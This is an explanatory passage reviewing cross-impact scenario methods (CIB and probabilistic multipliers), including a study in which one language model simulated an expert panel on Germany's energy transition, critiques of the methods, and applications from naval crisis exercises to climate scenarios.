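With three states, averaging can even produce an outcome that neither expert expected. Suppose the build-out can be fast, moderate or slow, and only the energy price affects it. One expert thinks high prices attract investors and rates their impact on the three states at +2, +1 and −3. Another thinks high prices make construction too expensive and gives −3, +1 and +2. The averages are −0.5, +1 and −0.5, so the result is a moderate build-out. That may be a sensible compromise if both effects are real and about equally strong. If only one expert is right, the result is wrong whichever expert that is.

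How experts use the scale matters again when an analyst combines their matrices. Suppose one expert rates the influence of support on the build-out at 2 and that of the price at 1, and another gives 1 and 2. The totals are 3 and 3, so the cheap-energy scenario just passes. If the second expert doubles every rating, the results from their own matrix stay the same, but the totals become 4 and 5 and the scenario fails. The analyst could first rescale each expert's ratings to a similar average size. This would stop the second expert from gaining influence merely by using bigger numbers, but it would also shrink the ratings of someone who has good reason to think the influences are unusually strong.

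Evaluating each matrix separately preserves each expert's view of the system. A scenario that appears in most of the matrices doesn't depend on one person. If a scenario appears in only a few, the analyst can look for the ratings that caused the disagreement. However, every expert has to fill in the whole matrix, and a one-point difference in a rating can remove a scenario with a low margin from an expert's list. The quorum is also arbitrary, since the method doesn't specify whether a scenario should appear in half the matrices or three quarters of them.

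Thompson and colleagues computed scenarios only from the median matrix, so their study doesn't compare combining the experts' matrices with evaluating each one separately. It seems safest to evaluate the matrices separately first, and to average them only when the experts agree on the direction of each influence and differ about its strength. When they disagree about direction, they should discuss their reasons before anyone combines the numbers.

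### Experts simulated by a language model

In their study of Germany's energy transition, Ross and Ross replaced human experts with one language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which played all five members of a panel. The members specialised in policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. In a simulated workshop, the panel first agreed on the scope of the study, the 15 descriptors and their states. It then rated all 1,890 cells of the matrix (210 pairs of descriptors with nine cells each) and gave its confidence in each rating. Finally, it chose the starting states and added special rules. For example, fast permits promote a strong electricity grid by one extra point when public acceptance is high.

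The simulated experts had instructions to criticise one another and not to agree too quickly. After each discussion, the model had to record any dissent, state one agreed answer and give the reasons for it. It worked through the matrix in batches because there was too much text to process at once.

A second panel of ten simulated stakeholders, including industry, labour unions and environmental groups, then compared four of the 10,000 simulated paths and selected one. A third panel turned that path into figures for energy models. The selected path reaches net-zero emissions, but this is weak evidence of what stakeholders want, because Ross and Ross had told the second panel to prefer paths that did.

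The study compared the original matrix with randomly disturbed versions of it, and the four candidate paths with one another. It did not compare the simulated experts with human ones. It therefore shows that a language model can complete the whole procedure, but not that its ratings are similar to those human experts would give, or as accurate.

The five simulated experts are also much less independent than five people. One model generated all their arguments, so any mistake it learned about energy policy can appear in all of them. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert. That might help, although models trained on similar text could still share many errors.

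Random disturbances are a poor substitute for a second panel because they mostly cancel out. Ross and Ross added an independent random error to each rating, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Fourteen descriptors can influence any one state, so errors of that size would typically change its impact score by about 1.1. If a shared bias made the model rate all 14 influences 0.3 too high, the score would be 4.2 too high. The disturbances can therefore show that a scenario survives independent errors, but not that it would survive a shared bias.

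Ross and Ross say the approach can produce a set of scenarios in days instead of months, which could help places that can't afford a large panel. The transcript of the discussions is more than 250,000 words long and lets a reader look up the reasons for a decision, which is seldom possible with a human workshop. Ross and Ross call this a "Glass Box" validation standard. The transcript makes the ratings easier to check, but it doesn't show that they are right, because a model can give a convincing reason for a wrong rating.

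Human experts could use the simulated matrix as a first draft, and the procedure lets them step in at any stage. They might then accept ratings that they would not have given themselves, especially after reviewing several hundred cells. A fair test would give the same descriptors to two human panels that had not seen the model's answers. If the model's matrix differed from the two human matrices no more than those differed from each other, the simulated panel would be a reasonable substitute for another human panel.

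## Is a consistent scenario a likely one?

Two of the wind matrix's eight scenarios are consistent, one with cheap energy and one with expensive energy. A planner could conclude that the system would stay in either scenario once it got there, that both are plausible, that one of them will probably happen, or that a plan only has to work in those two. CIB supports some of these conclusions much better than others.

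### Four readings of the same list

The Cascade Institute describes CIB as a method for identifying "possible stable futures", which is the safest reading. A consistent scenario is stable almost by definition, because none of its descriptors has a higher-scoring state to move to. If the ratings are right and nothing outside the matrix changes, the system should stay in that scenario.

Weimer-Jehle says that CIB identifies "plausible configurations", which claims a little more than consistency. A consistent scenario is usually plausible because a writer can explain each part by the others, though there may be no way to reach it from the present. An inconsistent scenario can also be plausible, like the one with expensive energy, strong support and wind farms still under construction. Consistency is therefore a good reason to take a scenario seriously, but inconsistency is a much weaker reason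 to dismiss one.

The calculation does not show that consistent scenarios are likely. Suppose a matrix with ten two-state descriptors has one consistent scenario, and each descriptor has an 80 percent chance of being in the state that this scenario assumes, regardless of the others. All ten match the scenario in 0.8¹⁰ of futures, or about 11 percent. Exactly one descriptor differs in 27 percent of futures, and exactly two differ in 30 percent. The consistent scenario is still the most likely single combination, but the future is about five times as likely to differ from it in one or two descriptors as to match it completely.

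The fourth reading, that a plan only has to work in the consistent scenarios, is the hardest to defend. People insure their houses against fire because a fire, though unlikely, would do so much damage. The consistency test doesn't measure how much damage a scenario would do, so it can't show which futures a planner may safely ignore.

### Weights and margins as probabilities

Using CIB weights as probabilities would treat all starting scenarios as equally likely, although the present resembles some of them much more than others. In the population matrix, succession under the global rule reaches the scenario with low population, high income and high education from 15 of the 27 starting scenarios, which would give it a probability of 56 percent. The probabilities would also depend on the update rule. Switching from the global to the adiabatic rule would raise the probability of the "demographic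 trap" from 4 to 22 percent without any change in the experts' ratings.

The number of states the analyst lists also affects the weights. In the wind example, each consistent scenario has a weight of 4 under the adiabatic rule. If the analyst divides "slow build-out" into "slow" and "none" and gives both the ratings that "slow" had, there are now 12 starting scenarios. If build-out is last on the adiabatic list, 8 of them lead to expensive energy and 4 to cheap energy. Using two labels instead of one has raised the apparent probability of expensive energy from 50 to 67 percent.

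Consistency margins don't work as probabilities either, because rescaling the impacts can reverse how the margins rank scenarios. Multiplying all the impacts on one descriptor by the same positive number leaves the consistent scenarios unchanged, but it also multiplies that descriptor's margins. Suppose scenario A has margins of 1 and 4 for two descriptors, scenario B has 3 and 2, and all the other margins are higher than these. A scenario's overall margin is its lowest one, so B ranks higher, 2 to 1. Tripling the impacts on the first descriptor changes the margins to 3 and 4 for A and to 9 and 2 for B, so A then ranks higher, 3 to 2. The margin is still useful for showing how large an error in the ratings can be before a scenario becomes inconsistent.

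### The futures that CIB discards

In *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Ahti Salo, Edoardo Tosoni, Juho Roponen and Derek Bunn object to CIB mainly because of the scenarios it leaves out. Their example, from Weimer-Jehle's 2006 article, has five factors, four with three outcomes each and one with four. Only three of the 3⁴ × 4 = 324 possible scenarios are consistent. Such short lists are common in teaching examples. The example of the five acquaintances has 2 consistent scenarios out of 243, and the imaginary country Somewhereland, which Weimer-Jehle uses throughout the 2023 book, has 10 out of 486.

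Salo and colleagues also construct two matrices that have no consistent scenario. In one, every factor's outcomes have a natural order and the ratings change steadily along that order, so erratic ratings do not explain the lack of a consistent scenario. They conclude that the consistency rule can be too strict to produce a comprehensive set of scenarios.

Their most serious objection concerns risk. The total probability of harm is a sum over every possible scenario s:

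P(harm) = the sum of P(harm | s) × P(s)

Every term is zero or positive, so leaving out scenarios can only lower the total, unless the analyst raises the remaining terms to compensate. Suppose the consistent scenarios have a combined probability of 60 percent and a 1 percent chance of an accident, while the figures for the discarded scenarios are 40 percent and 10 percent. The true risk is 0.6 + 4.0 = 4.6 percent. An analyst who used only the consistent scenarios would report a risk of 1 percent at most.

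For something like a nuclear waste store, underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it, because a disaster is worse than unnecessary precautions. Regulators therefore often require *conservative* estimates, which may be too high but must not be too low. CIB can't guarantee this, because its list of consistent scenarios could leave out a dangerous future if one descriptor has a slightly higher-scoring alternative state.

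### How well do the replies work?

Published responses to the critique are scarce. The IDEAS index lists one citation of *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, in a 2025 paper by Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki about generating diverse and plausible sets of scenarios. The index lists no reply from Weimer-Jehle, but it is incomplete and misses a later paper by Roponen and Salo that builds directly on the critique. Weimer-Jehle's own work still contains several answers to the critique.

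One fair defence of CIB is that it is for exploring how a system fits together, not for measuring risk. Salo and colleagues accept part of this defence. They say that a short list of scenarios may not matter much when the stakes are low or when the main purpose is for an organisation to learn. But exploration also requires variety, so three scenarios out of 324 may be too few for that purpose as well. Weimer-Jehle lists incomplete exploration among the method's limitations.

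Another answer is to admit scenarios that are nearly consistent. Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with an "oil price" matrix, apparently the same example that Salo and colleagues criticise. The matrix has three fully consistent scenarios, and Weimer-Jehle lists all those with an inconsistency of up to 1. In the book, the significance of an inconsistency also depends on the number of descriptors, which is sensible because errors accumulate as more ratings are added together. If the errors are independent, the typical error in a sum of 16 ratings is twice that in a sum of four.

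In the wind example, a tolerance of 1 would add nothing, because opposite states have opposite signs and so all the margins are even numbers. A tolerance of 2 would add two scenarios, including the plausible one with expensive energy, strong support and fast building. But tripling the impacts on the price would raise the inconsistency of both from 2 to 6 and exclude them again. The rules that keep fully consistent scenarios consistent when experts use the scale differently don't apply to scenarios that are consistent only within a tolerance.

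Including nearly consistent scenarios makes the list more varied, but it only partly answers the objection about risk. Scenarios are still selected by their impact scores, whether or not they are dangerous, so a disaster in which several things go strongly against expectations would still be missing.

The reply about empty lists is stronger. A matrix with no consistent scenario must have a cycle, as the wind example does when the price has a stronger effect. Suppose one person always copies a friend, and the friend always wants to disagree. No pair of opinions is stable, so an empty list is the correct result. The judgements here are reasonable, although Salo and colleagues say that an empty list can be attributed to inconsistent ones. A planner who needs scenarios still has a problem, though, because the steps of a cycle depend on the update rule.

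Salo and colleagues also concede that CIB need not make a system look safer than it is, provided that analysts deliberately select scenarios with significant risks and allow for the ones they leave out. They still object that CIB has no theory for deciding when such adjustments are sufficient, and this objection seems right. An analyst can add a severe earthquake to the list by hand, but can't tell from the ratings how much probability remains in the futures left off it.

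Analysts can also get a wider range of scenarios without using probabilities. Salo and colleagues recommend a method by Seeve and Vilkkumaa, who applied it for Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency. It measures how plausible scenarios are and how much they differ, then searches for a good set. This handles variety better than a yes-or-no test does, but analysts still can't calculate total risk from a diverse set of scenarios.

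### A multiplier with no direction

To calculate that total, Salo and colleagues replace the CIB rating with a ratio of probabilities. For two outcomes a and b, the *cross-impact multiplier* is

C = P(a|b) / P(a)

The multiplier is the factor by which the probability of a changes when one learns that b occurs. A multiplier of 2 means twice as likely, 0.5 means half as likely, and 1 means that b provides no information about a. This differs from an odds ratio, which multiplies the odds instead of the probability.

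The symmetry rule for conditional probabilities makes the multiplier the same in both directions:

C = P(a and b) / [P(a) × P(b)] = P(b|a) / P(b)

Experts therefore have to answer only one question for each pair of outcomes, but the answer can't show which outcome causes the other, or whether either does. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross‐impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, give the example of two fire alarms, one that detects heat and one that detects smoke. If one is ringing, the other is more likely to be ringing too, although neither sets the other off.

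Cheap tunnelling links the fast underground train and the nuclear waste store in the same way, with a multiplier of 1.3. The multiplier, like any ordinary conditional probability, is therefore unsuitable for testing policies.

CIB rates the two directions of influence separately. In the wind matrix, a multiplier would replace the ratings in both directions with a single number for how often high prices and fast building coincide, so the data would no longer contain the loop between them.

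Multipliers must also satisfy rules that don't apply to CIB ratings. The average multiplier across all the outcomes of a factor, weighted by their probabilities, must be 1. If the store has a 50 percent chance and its presence multiplies the train's probability by 1.3, its absence must multiply it by 0.7. A multiplier also can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two initial probabilities, or a probability would go above 1. For an outcome with a 90 percent chance, the highest multiplier is about 1.11.

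### Finding the worst case that fits

Even a perfect set of pairwise multipliers does not determine the probabilities of whole scenarios. Salo and colleagues therefore consider every probability distribution that fits the experts' statements. Their program treats the probability of each scenario as an unknown, then finds the highest and lowest total risk consistent with those statements.

In an invented example of these bounds, a flood has a 20 percent chance, a pump failure has a 10 percent chance, and damage occurs only if both happen. The initial probabilities alone allow anything from no overlap to a flood in every case of pump failure, so the probability of damage is between 0 and 10 percent. If experts add that a flood makes pump failure one to two times as likely, the lower bound becomes 0.20 × 0.10 × 1 = 2 percent and the upper bound 0.20 × 0.10 × 2 = 4 percent.

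If the authorities tolerate a risk of 5 percent, the system is safe under every distribution that fits the statements, and if they tolerate only 1 percent, it is unsafe under all of them. If the limit is 3 percent, the system is safe under some of these distributions and unsafe under others, so the analysts have to collect more information.

Experts can give ranges instead of exact numbers, and they can combine multipliers with conditional probabilities. Before an expert adds a statement, the program can calculate the range of answers that would fit the earlier ones. This prevents contradictions, but it also gives the first answers a lot of influence. If an expert made an early mistake, the program would exclude correct later answers until someone fixed it.

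### The waste repository at Dessel

Salo and colleagues demonstrate the method on a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. The example has nine factors, including earthquakes, water flow, cracks and the decay of the barriers. Seven have two outcomes and two have three, which makes 1,152 scenarios. Each scenario has an estimated probability that people will receive a radiation dose above a safety limit. For one scenario with a less severe earthquake, low water flow and very small cracks, this probability is 0.678.

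The upper bound on the total risk fell as they added information:

| Information used | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|
| Initial probabilities only | 0.576 |
| Plus multipliers for factors with a direct link | 0.571 |
| Plus near-independence among six factors | 0.427 |

In this example, nearly all the improvement came from assuming that six factors are almost independent of one another, with multipliers between 0.995 and 1.005. The multipliers for linked factors made almost no difference, although some were large. A major earthquake, for instance, made rapid decay of the barriers between 1.6 and 7 times as likely.

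Salo and colleagues stress that the numbers are illustrative and don't indicate whether the repository is safe. The bounds are also less conservative than the method requires. They explain that a true upper bound requires an upper estimate of the harm in every scenario, but the example uses an average of three earlier figures. The ranges for the initial probabilities also exclude the lowest and highest 5 percent of values sampled from an earlier model. The calculation finds the worst case only within these choices, so the real risk could be higher.

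The initial probabilities and the multipliers came from that earlier model, a network of probabilities for the same repository. The example shows that the optimisation works on a problem of realistic size, but it doesn't show whether a panel of experts could have supplied the same information.

### One distribution for 3D printing in Finland

Roponen and Salo expected experts to have trouble with this. Even in their small fictional example about electricity on an island, multipliers that look reasonable produce joint probabilities that add up to 1.014 instead of 1. Their method accepts such contradictions and searches for a coherent distribution close to the experts' answers.

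For each pair of outcomes, the target is the multiplier times the two initial probabilities. If one outcome has a probability of 0.4, another has 0.2, and the multiplier is 2, both should occur together in 16 percent of futures. As in SMIC 74, the program minimises the squared differences between these targets and the summed probabilities of the matching scenarios. It adds one factor at a time:

1. It starts with the initial probabilities of the first factor.
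2. For the next factor, it estimates the probability of each outcome given the outcomes already included, while keeping the factor's initial probabilities exactly as the experts stated them.
3. It multiplies these by the probabilities of the earlier combinations, then moves on to another factor.

Experts can simplify the work by declaring two factors *conditionally independent*, which means that once certain other factors are known, knowing one of the two doesn't help to estimate the other. On the fictional island, the amounts of nuclear power and energy storage are both connected to wind and solar power. Once the amount of wind and solar is known, nuclear power provides no further information about storage, so the program can leave it out when estimating storage.

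Roponen and Salo used the method with the Finnish Defence Forces to study the future of 3D printing up to 2035. After a literature review and interviews, experts from the military and research met in a four-hour online workshop. They settled on 11 factors, such as printing costs, regulation and the use of printed spare parts. Each factor had three possible outcomes, which makes 177,147 scenarios. A laptop calculated all their probabilities in 3.9 seconds, whereas fitting every scenario at once had exhausted the memory of larger computers at tens of thousands.

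The experts rated the connections on a scale from −3 to +3, like the one in CIB, but here the ratings stood for multipliers of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 1½, 2 and 3, and the experts could see this translation. In CIB, adding the same number to every entry in a row has no effect, but here a row with no negative ratings and at least one positive one is a contradiction, because the outcomes of one factor can't become more likely without others becoming less likely. The experts produced such a row for the effect of stable industry growth on printing costs. Multipliers can also raise the probability of a very likely outcome above 100 percent. The experts gave ordinary regulation of 3D printing a 90 percent chance, so a rating of +1 would have raised it to 135 percent.

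According to the results, there is a 41 percent chance that printed spare parts will have little importance in both peacetime and a crisis. Much of this figure comes directly from the experts' initial estimates. They gave low importance a probability of 70 percent in peacetime and 45 percent in a crisis, which limits the chance of both to between 15 and 45 percent. The connections determined where in that range the result fell.

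The most likely combination of the seven factors outside the military's control had a probability of 8.62 percent. That is nearly 190 times the average for the 2,187 possible combinations, but it leaves a 91 percent chance that a different combination will occur. In this combination, printed parts are very likely to matter in a crisis but unlikely to in peacetime, so Roponen and Salo advise the military to prepare to use them before a crisis begins. In a more pessimistic combination, with a probability of 2.28 percent, printed parts are unlikely to matter at all. A CIB list could include both combinations but would not show that one was almost four times as likely as the other.

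These percentages depend partly on how Roponen and Salo's program chooses among possible distributions. Even if the experts had rated every pair, they would have supplied only 495 multipliers, far too few to determine the probabilities of 177,147 scenarios. Several distributions can fit the ratings equally well, and the program tends to choose a fairly even one. Roponen and Salo acknowledge this and show how to search the others, for instance to find the one that makes a particular scenario as likely as possible. Reporting the range of probabilities that fit, alongside the 8.62 percent, would show how much of that figure came from the experts. The order in which factors enter the calculation can also affect the result, since earlier factors influence more of it.

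They also draw advice from the model that depends on knowing what causes what. In the model, printed spare parts have almost no chance of becoming important if the military has very limited access to digital models of the parts, so Roponen and Salo recommend starting a library of such models soon. The advice is sensible because nobody can print a part without a digital model of it, but that reason comes from knowledge about printing. The multiplier alone would fit equally well if important uses of printing led the military to build the library.

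### What the experts have to supply

Probabilistic methods don't necessarily require more numbers than CIB. For ten factors with three outcomes each, a probabilistic method uses 405 multipliers, while a CIB matrix has 810 cells. Because the numbers in each method must add up in set ways, only 180 of the multipliers and 540 of the cells can be chosen independently. The probabilistic method also needs 20 initial probabilities, two for each factor, since the third follows from the other two.

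The individual questions are harder to answer, however, because a multiplier has to include the indirect connections and common causes that CIB asks people to leave out. An expert who knows that high prices attract investors can also give a CIB rating without knowing how likely high prices are.

Calculating a total risk also requires an estimate of the harm in every scenario. At Dessel, computer models could help provide the 1,152 estimates, but a panel discussing social change would have no such models. Salo and colleagues suggest estimating harm from only two or three factors when these matter most, which would make the task manageable but add another judgement.

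Panula-Ontto's *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight* describes AXIOM, a method that keeps some of the causal information that would otherwise be lost. It combines probabilities with directed causal influences and produces results comparable to those of a Bayesian network, a model that links factors through tables of conditional probabilities. In such a network, a three-state factor that depends on four other three-state factors needs a table with 81 rows, one for each combination of those four factors' states. AXIOM is easier for experts to fill in because it builds on separate impacts, but its users still have to choose functions that turn those impacts into changes in probability.

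## What have applications found, and has forecast accuracy been tested?

An application can show that people can carry out a cross-impact study, that the results change how they see a problem, or that the forecasts come true. Schindler's 1979 trial mainly examined whether people could use the method at all, and a 2012 study of climate scenarios examined whether it would reveal something experts had missed. Neither compared a forecast with what happened later.

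### A crisis exercise for naval officers

Schindler, a lieutenant studying at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wanted to know whether cross-impact analysis could help officials in a crisis, when they have little time and too much conflicting information. He chose Mitchell and Tydeman's version, which separates outcomes by the event settled first, partly because the calculations looked simple enough to do without a computer.

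Nine naval officers and a civilian professor considered an imaginary war in which a rebellion in Baluchistan had drawn in Afghanistan, Iran, Pakistan and the Soviet Union. They suggested 29 events that might follow, including ten possible American responses, and rated the probability and importance of each. Schindler kept three of the American responses and three other events because he thought six events were the most he could handle by hand.

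| Event | Average initial probability |
|---|---|
| Soviet and Afghan forces gain control of Baluchistan | 0.60 |
| The Soviet Union builds up its Indian Ocean squadron | 0.80 |
| The Soviet Union airlifts supplies to Afghanistan | 0.72 |
| The United States sends a carrier task force to the Indian Ocean | 0.76 |
| The United States evacuates civilians | 0.84 |
| The United States offers to negotiate a cease-fire | 0.64 |

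Each participant had to answer 75 questions, five for each of the 15 pairs formed by the six events. They had two days for each half of the questionnaire, and four days in total is a long time in a crisis, especially when the questions are about the next 14 days.

The participants found the work monotonous and disliked phrases such as "prior non-occurrence". Some had felt they knew too little about South Asia to contribute much when the group suggested events. The group tended to suggest events in chains, each following from the one before, which made Schindler doubt that people naturally think about events separately. Such chains are awkward for a questionnaire, but they also suggest that the officers had plenty of ideas about how events were connected.

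### An arithmetic mistake

Schindler averaged the answers and calculated the probabilities of the eight ordered outcomes for each pair. All 15 pairs gave impossible results, with probabilities below 0 or above 1, so he couldn't fill in the matrix or produce any scenarios.

The officers' answers don't seem to have been the problem. For the first two events in the table, the group gave control of Baluchistan a 66 percent chance if the naval build-up came first and a 56 percent chance if the build-up had already failed to happen. They gave the build-up an 83 percent chance after control and an 80 percent chance after a failure to gain control. If both events occurred, they gave a 23 percent chance that control came first. The table compares Schindler's results with the solution of Mitchell and Tydeman's equations for the same answers.

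| Settled first | Settled second | Schindler's result | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control gained | Squadron built up | 2.6 | 0.11 |
| Control gained | Squadron not built up | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Control not gained | Squadron built up | −9.7 | 0.11 |
| Control not gained | Squadron not built up | −2.4 | 0.03 |
| Squadron built up | Control gained | 8.7 | 0.38 |
| Squadron built up | Control not gained | 4.5 | 0.20 |
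| Squadron not built up | Control gained | 39.3 | 0.08 |
| Squadron not built up | Control not gained | 30.9 | 0.07 |
| **Total** | | **74.4** | **1.00** |

The eight probabilities have to add up to 1, but Schindler's add up to about 74. His figures match the five answers about order and influence but not the two initial probabilities or the total, so the mistake must be in the part of the calculation that uses those three values. Solving the equations correctly gives valid probabilities for all 15 pairs.

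Schindler also looked for another kind of order in his results by ranking the eight outcomes for each pair. Seven of the 15 rankings had a symmetrical pattern, which chance would produce only about 1 percent of the time. He took this as a sign that the officers had thought consistently, though not in terms of probabilities, and suggested that later studies might treat their answers as something like correlations. But he had ranked the mistaken figures, so the pattern is not evidence of how the officers thought.

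The trial therefore went better than Schindler believed, but it was an easy test of coherence. Most of the averaged answers changed an event's probability by less than ten percentage points, and estimates of such small effects are unlikely to contradict one another. Averaging may also have hidden incoherent answers from individuals.

Nobody used the results to make a decision, and no second group worked on the same crisis without a matrix, so it remained unknown whether the results would have helped anyone in a crisis. The officers had forecast what would follow an imaginary war over Baluchistan, so real events, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, couldn't show whether they were right. Schindler concluded that cross-impact analysis was still "a developmental methodology".

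### The futures missing from climate research

CIB's best-known application concerns scenarios that researchers were already using. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). They belonged to four families, each built around a storyline. The A1 storyline, for example, has very rapid economic growth, a world population that peaks in mid-century, and the quick spread of efficient technology. It divides into a fossil-fuel group (A1FI), a non-fossil group (A1T) and a balanced one (A1B). The panel gave the scenarios no probabilities and treated them as equally valid.

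Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, started from the criticism that the usual way of writing such storylines did not adequately check whether their parts fitted together. Writers might also settle on a few futures and overlook others that fitted together just as well. To look for both problems, Schweizer and Kriegler used CIB to score the published storylines for consistency, then to construct and rank a very large number of other combinations of the same elements.

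The four main storylines varied widely in consistency. The ranking also showed that the published set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

Schweizer had done the first version of this work for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and summarized it in the *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*. Schweizer found that some SRES scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others were unstable and made more sense as transitions. Some very carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed any in the published set, were perfectly consistent and stayed consistent when Schweizer changed the ratings. The low-emission A1T scenarios were more sensitive to such changes and became much more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on clean energy.

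This is good evidence that CIB can show analysts possibilities they have missed. The SRES writers were experts who had worked on their scenarios for years, yet a systematic search found a kind of future they had neglected. That finding would have given a reason to plan for higher emissions to any reader who had assumed the published scenarios covered the important possibilities.

The lower consistency of some storylines is harder to interpret. As in the wind example, the consistency test can reject a transition even if governments are trying to bring it about. The A1T result also depended on how strongly environmental policy affects the energy system, which is one of the main disagreements in climate politics. Schweizer recommended making energy and emissions policies explicit in future scenarios, which would at least make that disagreement visible to readers.

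In *Telling better stories*, a commentary on the study, Kemp-Benedict (2012) concluded that CIB should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios. *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* argued more broadly that the logic behind socioeconomic scenarios had traditionally come from very subjective methods. Objectivity lets other people check and repeat the work, but a repeatable procedure can still give the wrong answer.

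CIB also helped prepare the next set of climate scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. A survey of 25 experts identified 13 factors that would make it harder or easier to cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Ratings from 19 experts then allowed a comparison of about 1.5 million combinations of those factors. One finding was that social factors such as the quality of government, which the large numerical models did not represent explicitly, could change which futures were internally consistent.

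### Did the climate study predict anything?

Schweizer's CIB results agreed with what researchers already knew about global emissions. She writes that the results "anticipated" observations that emissions had been following the highest rates the IPCC had considered, but the three papers she cites for those observations appeared between 2006 and 2008, and she finished her doctorate in 2010. The results would have been a prediction only if someone had recorded the ratings before the emissions figures came out.

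A few years of fast growth also don't show what emissions will be decades later. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that climate scenarios had far overestimated coal use because they were based on estimates of all the coal in the ground. In a passage reproduced in *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, an article from the American think tank AEI, they called futures with vast coal use "exceptionally unlikely". They were writing mainly about a later set of scenarios, so this doesn't directly refute Schweizer and Kriegler. But a carbon-intensive future that needs similar amounts of coal could be perfectly consistent and still very improbable. CIB would reveal this problem only if the matrix had a descriptor for how much coal people can mine at a profit.

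A simpler method can also widen the range of futures that analysts consider. For the second half of her doctorate, Schweizer estimated the highest and lowest plausible electricity demand in the United States in 2050 without a cross-impact matrix. She listed reasons demand might be very high or very low and calculated how much each would add or remove. Widespread use of plug-in hybrid cars, for instance, would add about 40 percent to a projection based on past trends, while greater efficiency could avoid about 40 percent of expected demand. Her range was much wider than those in two official outlooks.

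In both halves of the doctorate, careful work on the details revealed futures that standard projections had left out. Because the two halves dealt with different problems, comparing them can't show whether the matrix did better than a list of reasons would have. To test this, researchers would have to give several groups the same problem, have half of them use a matrix, and have the results assessed by judges who didn't know which groups had used it.

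### Linking the world to a country

Smaller studies often take global scenarios as given. A national water agency, for example, might use an IPCC scenario to study the effects on its own rivers. This makes sense if events in one country are too small to change the global scenario, but analysts have usually assumed this without checking.

*Large-scale scenarios as 'boundary conditions'* (Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha, 2019) identifies only one earlier formal proposal for linking scenarios in this way. That proposal, in *Systematically linking qualitative elements of scenarios across levels, scales, and sectors* (Schweizer and Kurniawan, 2016), put the factors from all levels into one large matrix. A computer could search this matrix in a reasonable time because many of the factors hardly affected one another.

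Kemp-Benedict and colleagues test whether a global scenario is stable under small disturbances from smaller scales. They start with a consistent scenario, change some of its descriptors to states that score almost as well, within a limit the analyst chooses, and then run succession. If the system always returns to the original scenario, smaller-scale studies can safely treat that scenario as fixed.

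Their example is an invented world with three descriptors and 36 possible scenarios. Four are consistent:

| Economy | Trade | Security stance | Consistency margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnant | Nationalist | Moderate | 0 |
| Stagnant | Nationalist | Alert | 0 |
| Moderate growth | Mixed | Relaxed | 1 |
| Moderate growth | Free trade | Moderate | 0 |

With a limit of three points, the two stagnant scenarios turn into each other, and so do the two growing ones. Kemp-Benedict and colleagues therefore merge each pair, leaving one stagnant world and one growing world. A country could plan for either without worrying that small disturbances would lead to the other.

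This conclusion depends on the succession rule. Suppose a disturbance moves the first scenario from nationalist to free trade. Under the global rule, which Kemp-Benedict and colleagues use, the system then alternates forever between free trade with stagnation and nationalist trade with growth. Under the local rule, the economy changes first because it fails by the largest margin, and the system settles into free trade with moderate growth, so the stagnant world can become a growing one. An analyst using a global scenario as a fixed background should check it under more than one rule.

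### Crises that affect one another

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, uses CIB to study what it calls a "polycrisis", the interaction of crises in different parts of the world system. Each of the ten descriptors in its model represents a whole global system, such as governance.

The method seems sensible, since crises in food, energy and politics clearly affect one another and nobody has an equation for all of them. But the calculation identifies stable states the world could settle into, while a crisis is usually a period of instability. The results may therefore be more useful for understanding what could follow a polycrisis than how one would unfold. The Cascade Institute's description outlines the planned model and illustrates it with arbitrary numbers, so it isn't evidence that the method works well for real crises.

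### Scoring probabilities

People do check other kinds of long-range forecast. Schweizer cites a review of long-term forecasts of US energy demand, which were on average almost 75 percent too high. Checking cross-impact analysis the same way would require forecasts written down in advance. Gordon and Hayward's test on the Minuteman missile doesn't qualify, because they already knew the outcome.

For methods that produce probabilities, scoring is straightforward. The *Brier score* of a forecast is

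(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If experts gave a fast underground train a 20 percent chance, the matrix raised this to 25 percent, and nobody built the train, the experts' score would be 0.04 and the matrix's 0.0625. If somebody did build it, the scores would be 0.64 and 0.5625.

The comparison with the experts' initial probabilities matters more than the score itself. A program could score well simply because its experts were good, and the matrix would then have added work without improving the forecasts.

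One event proves very little, and small improvements take many events to detect. Suppose experts give many unrelated events a 20 percent probability, the matrix gives them 25 percent, and 25 percent is right. The matrix's expected advantage would reach twice the typical random error after about 1,200 events. If the matrix correctly moved the probabilities from 20 to 40 percent, about 100 events would be enough. A typical study has between 10 and 40 events, many of them related, so even a large correction would take several studies to confirm.

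A better test would score combinations of events, because a list of separate probabilities leaves them out. Suppose two events each have a 50 percent chance, and the matrix implies that both will happen in 40 percent of futures, neither in another 40 percent, and each alone in 10 percent. Without the matrix, an analyst might treat the events as independent and give each of the four outcomes 25 percent. If both events happen, the matrix gave the actual outcome 1.6 times as much probability as the independence assumption did. If only one happens, the matrix gave it 0.4 times as much. These ratios can be multiplied across many unrelated pairs, and a product above 1 means the matrix did better. Roponen and Salo's probabilities for 3D printing in Finland could be tested this way in 2035, though a single study would provide only one outcome.

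Policy tests are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. Researchers would need to compare similar places that made different choices, such as a group of regions where only some subsidised tunnelling.

### Scoring a list of scenarios

A CIB list contains no probabilities, so it can't have a Brier score. The obvious test is whether the list included the actual future, but the result means little unless the length of the list is known. If 3 out of 324 scenarios are consistent, a random list of three would include the right one less than 1 percent of the time, so a hit would be impressive. If 200 were consistent, a random list of that length would include it more than 60 percent of the time.

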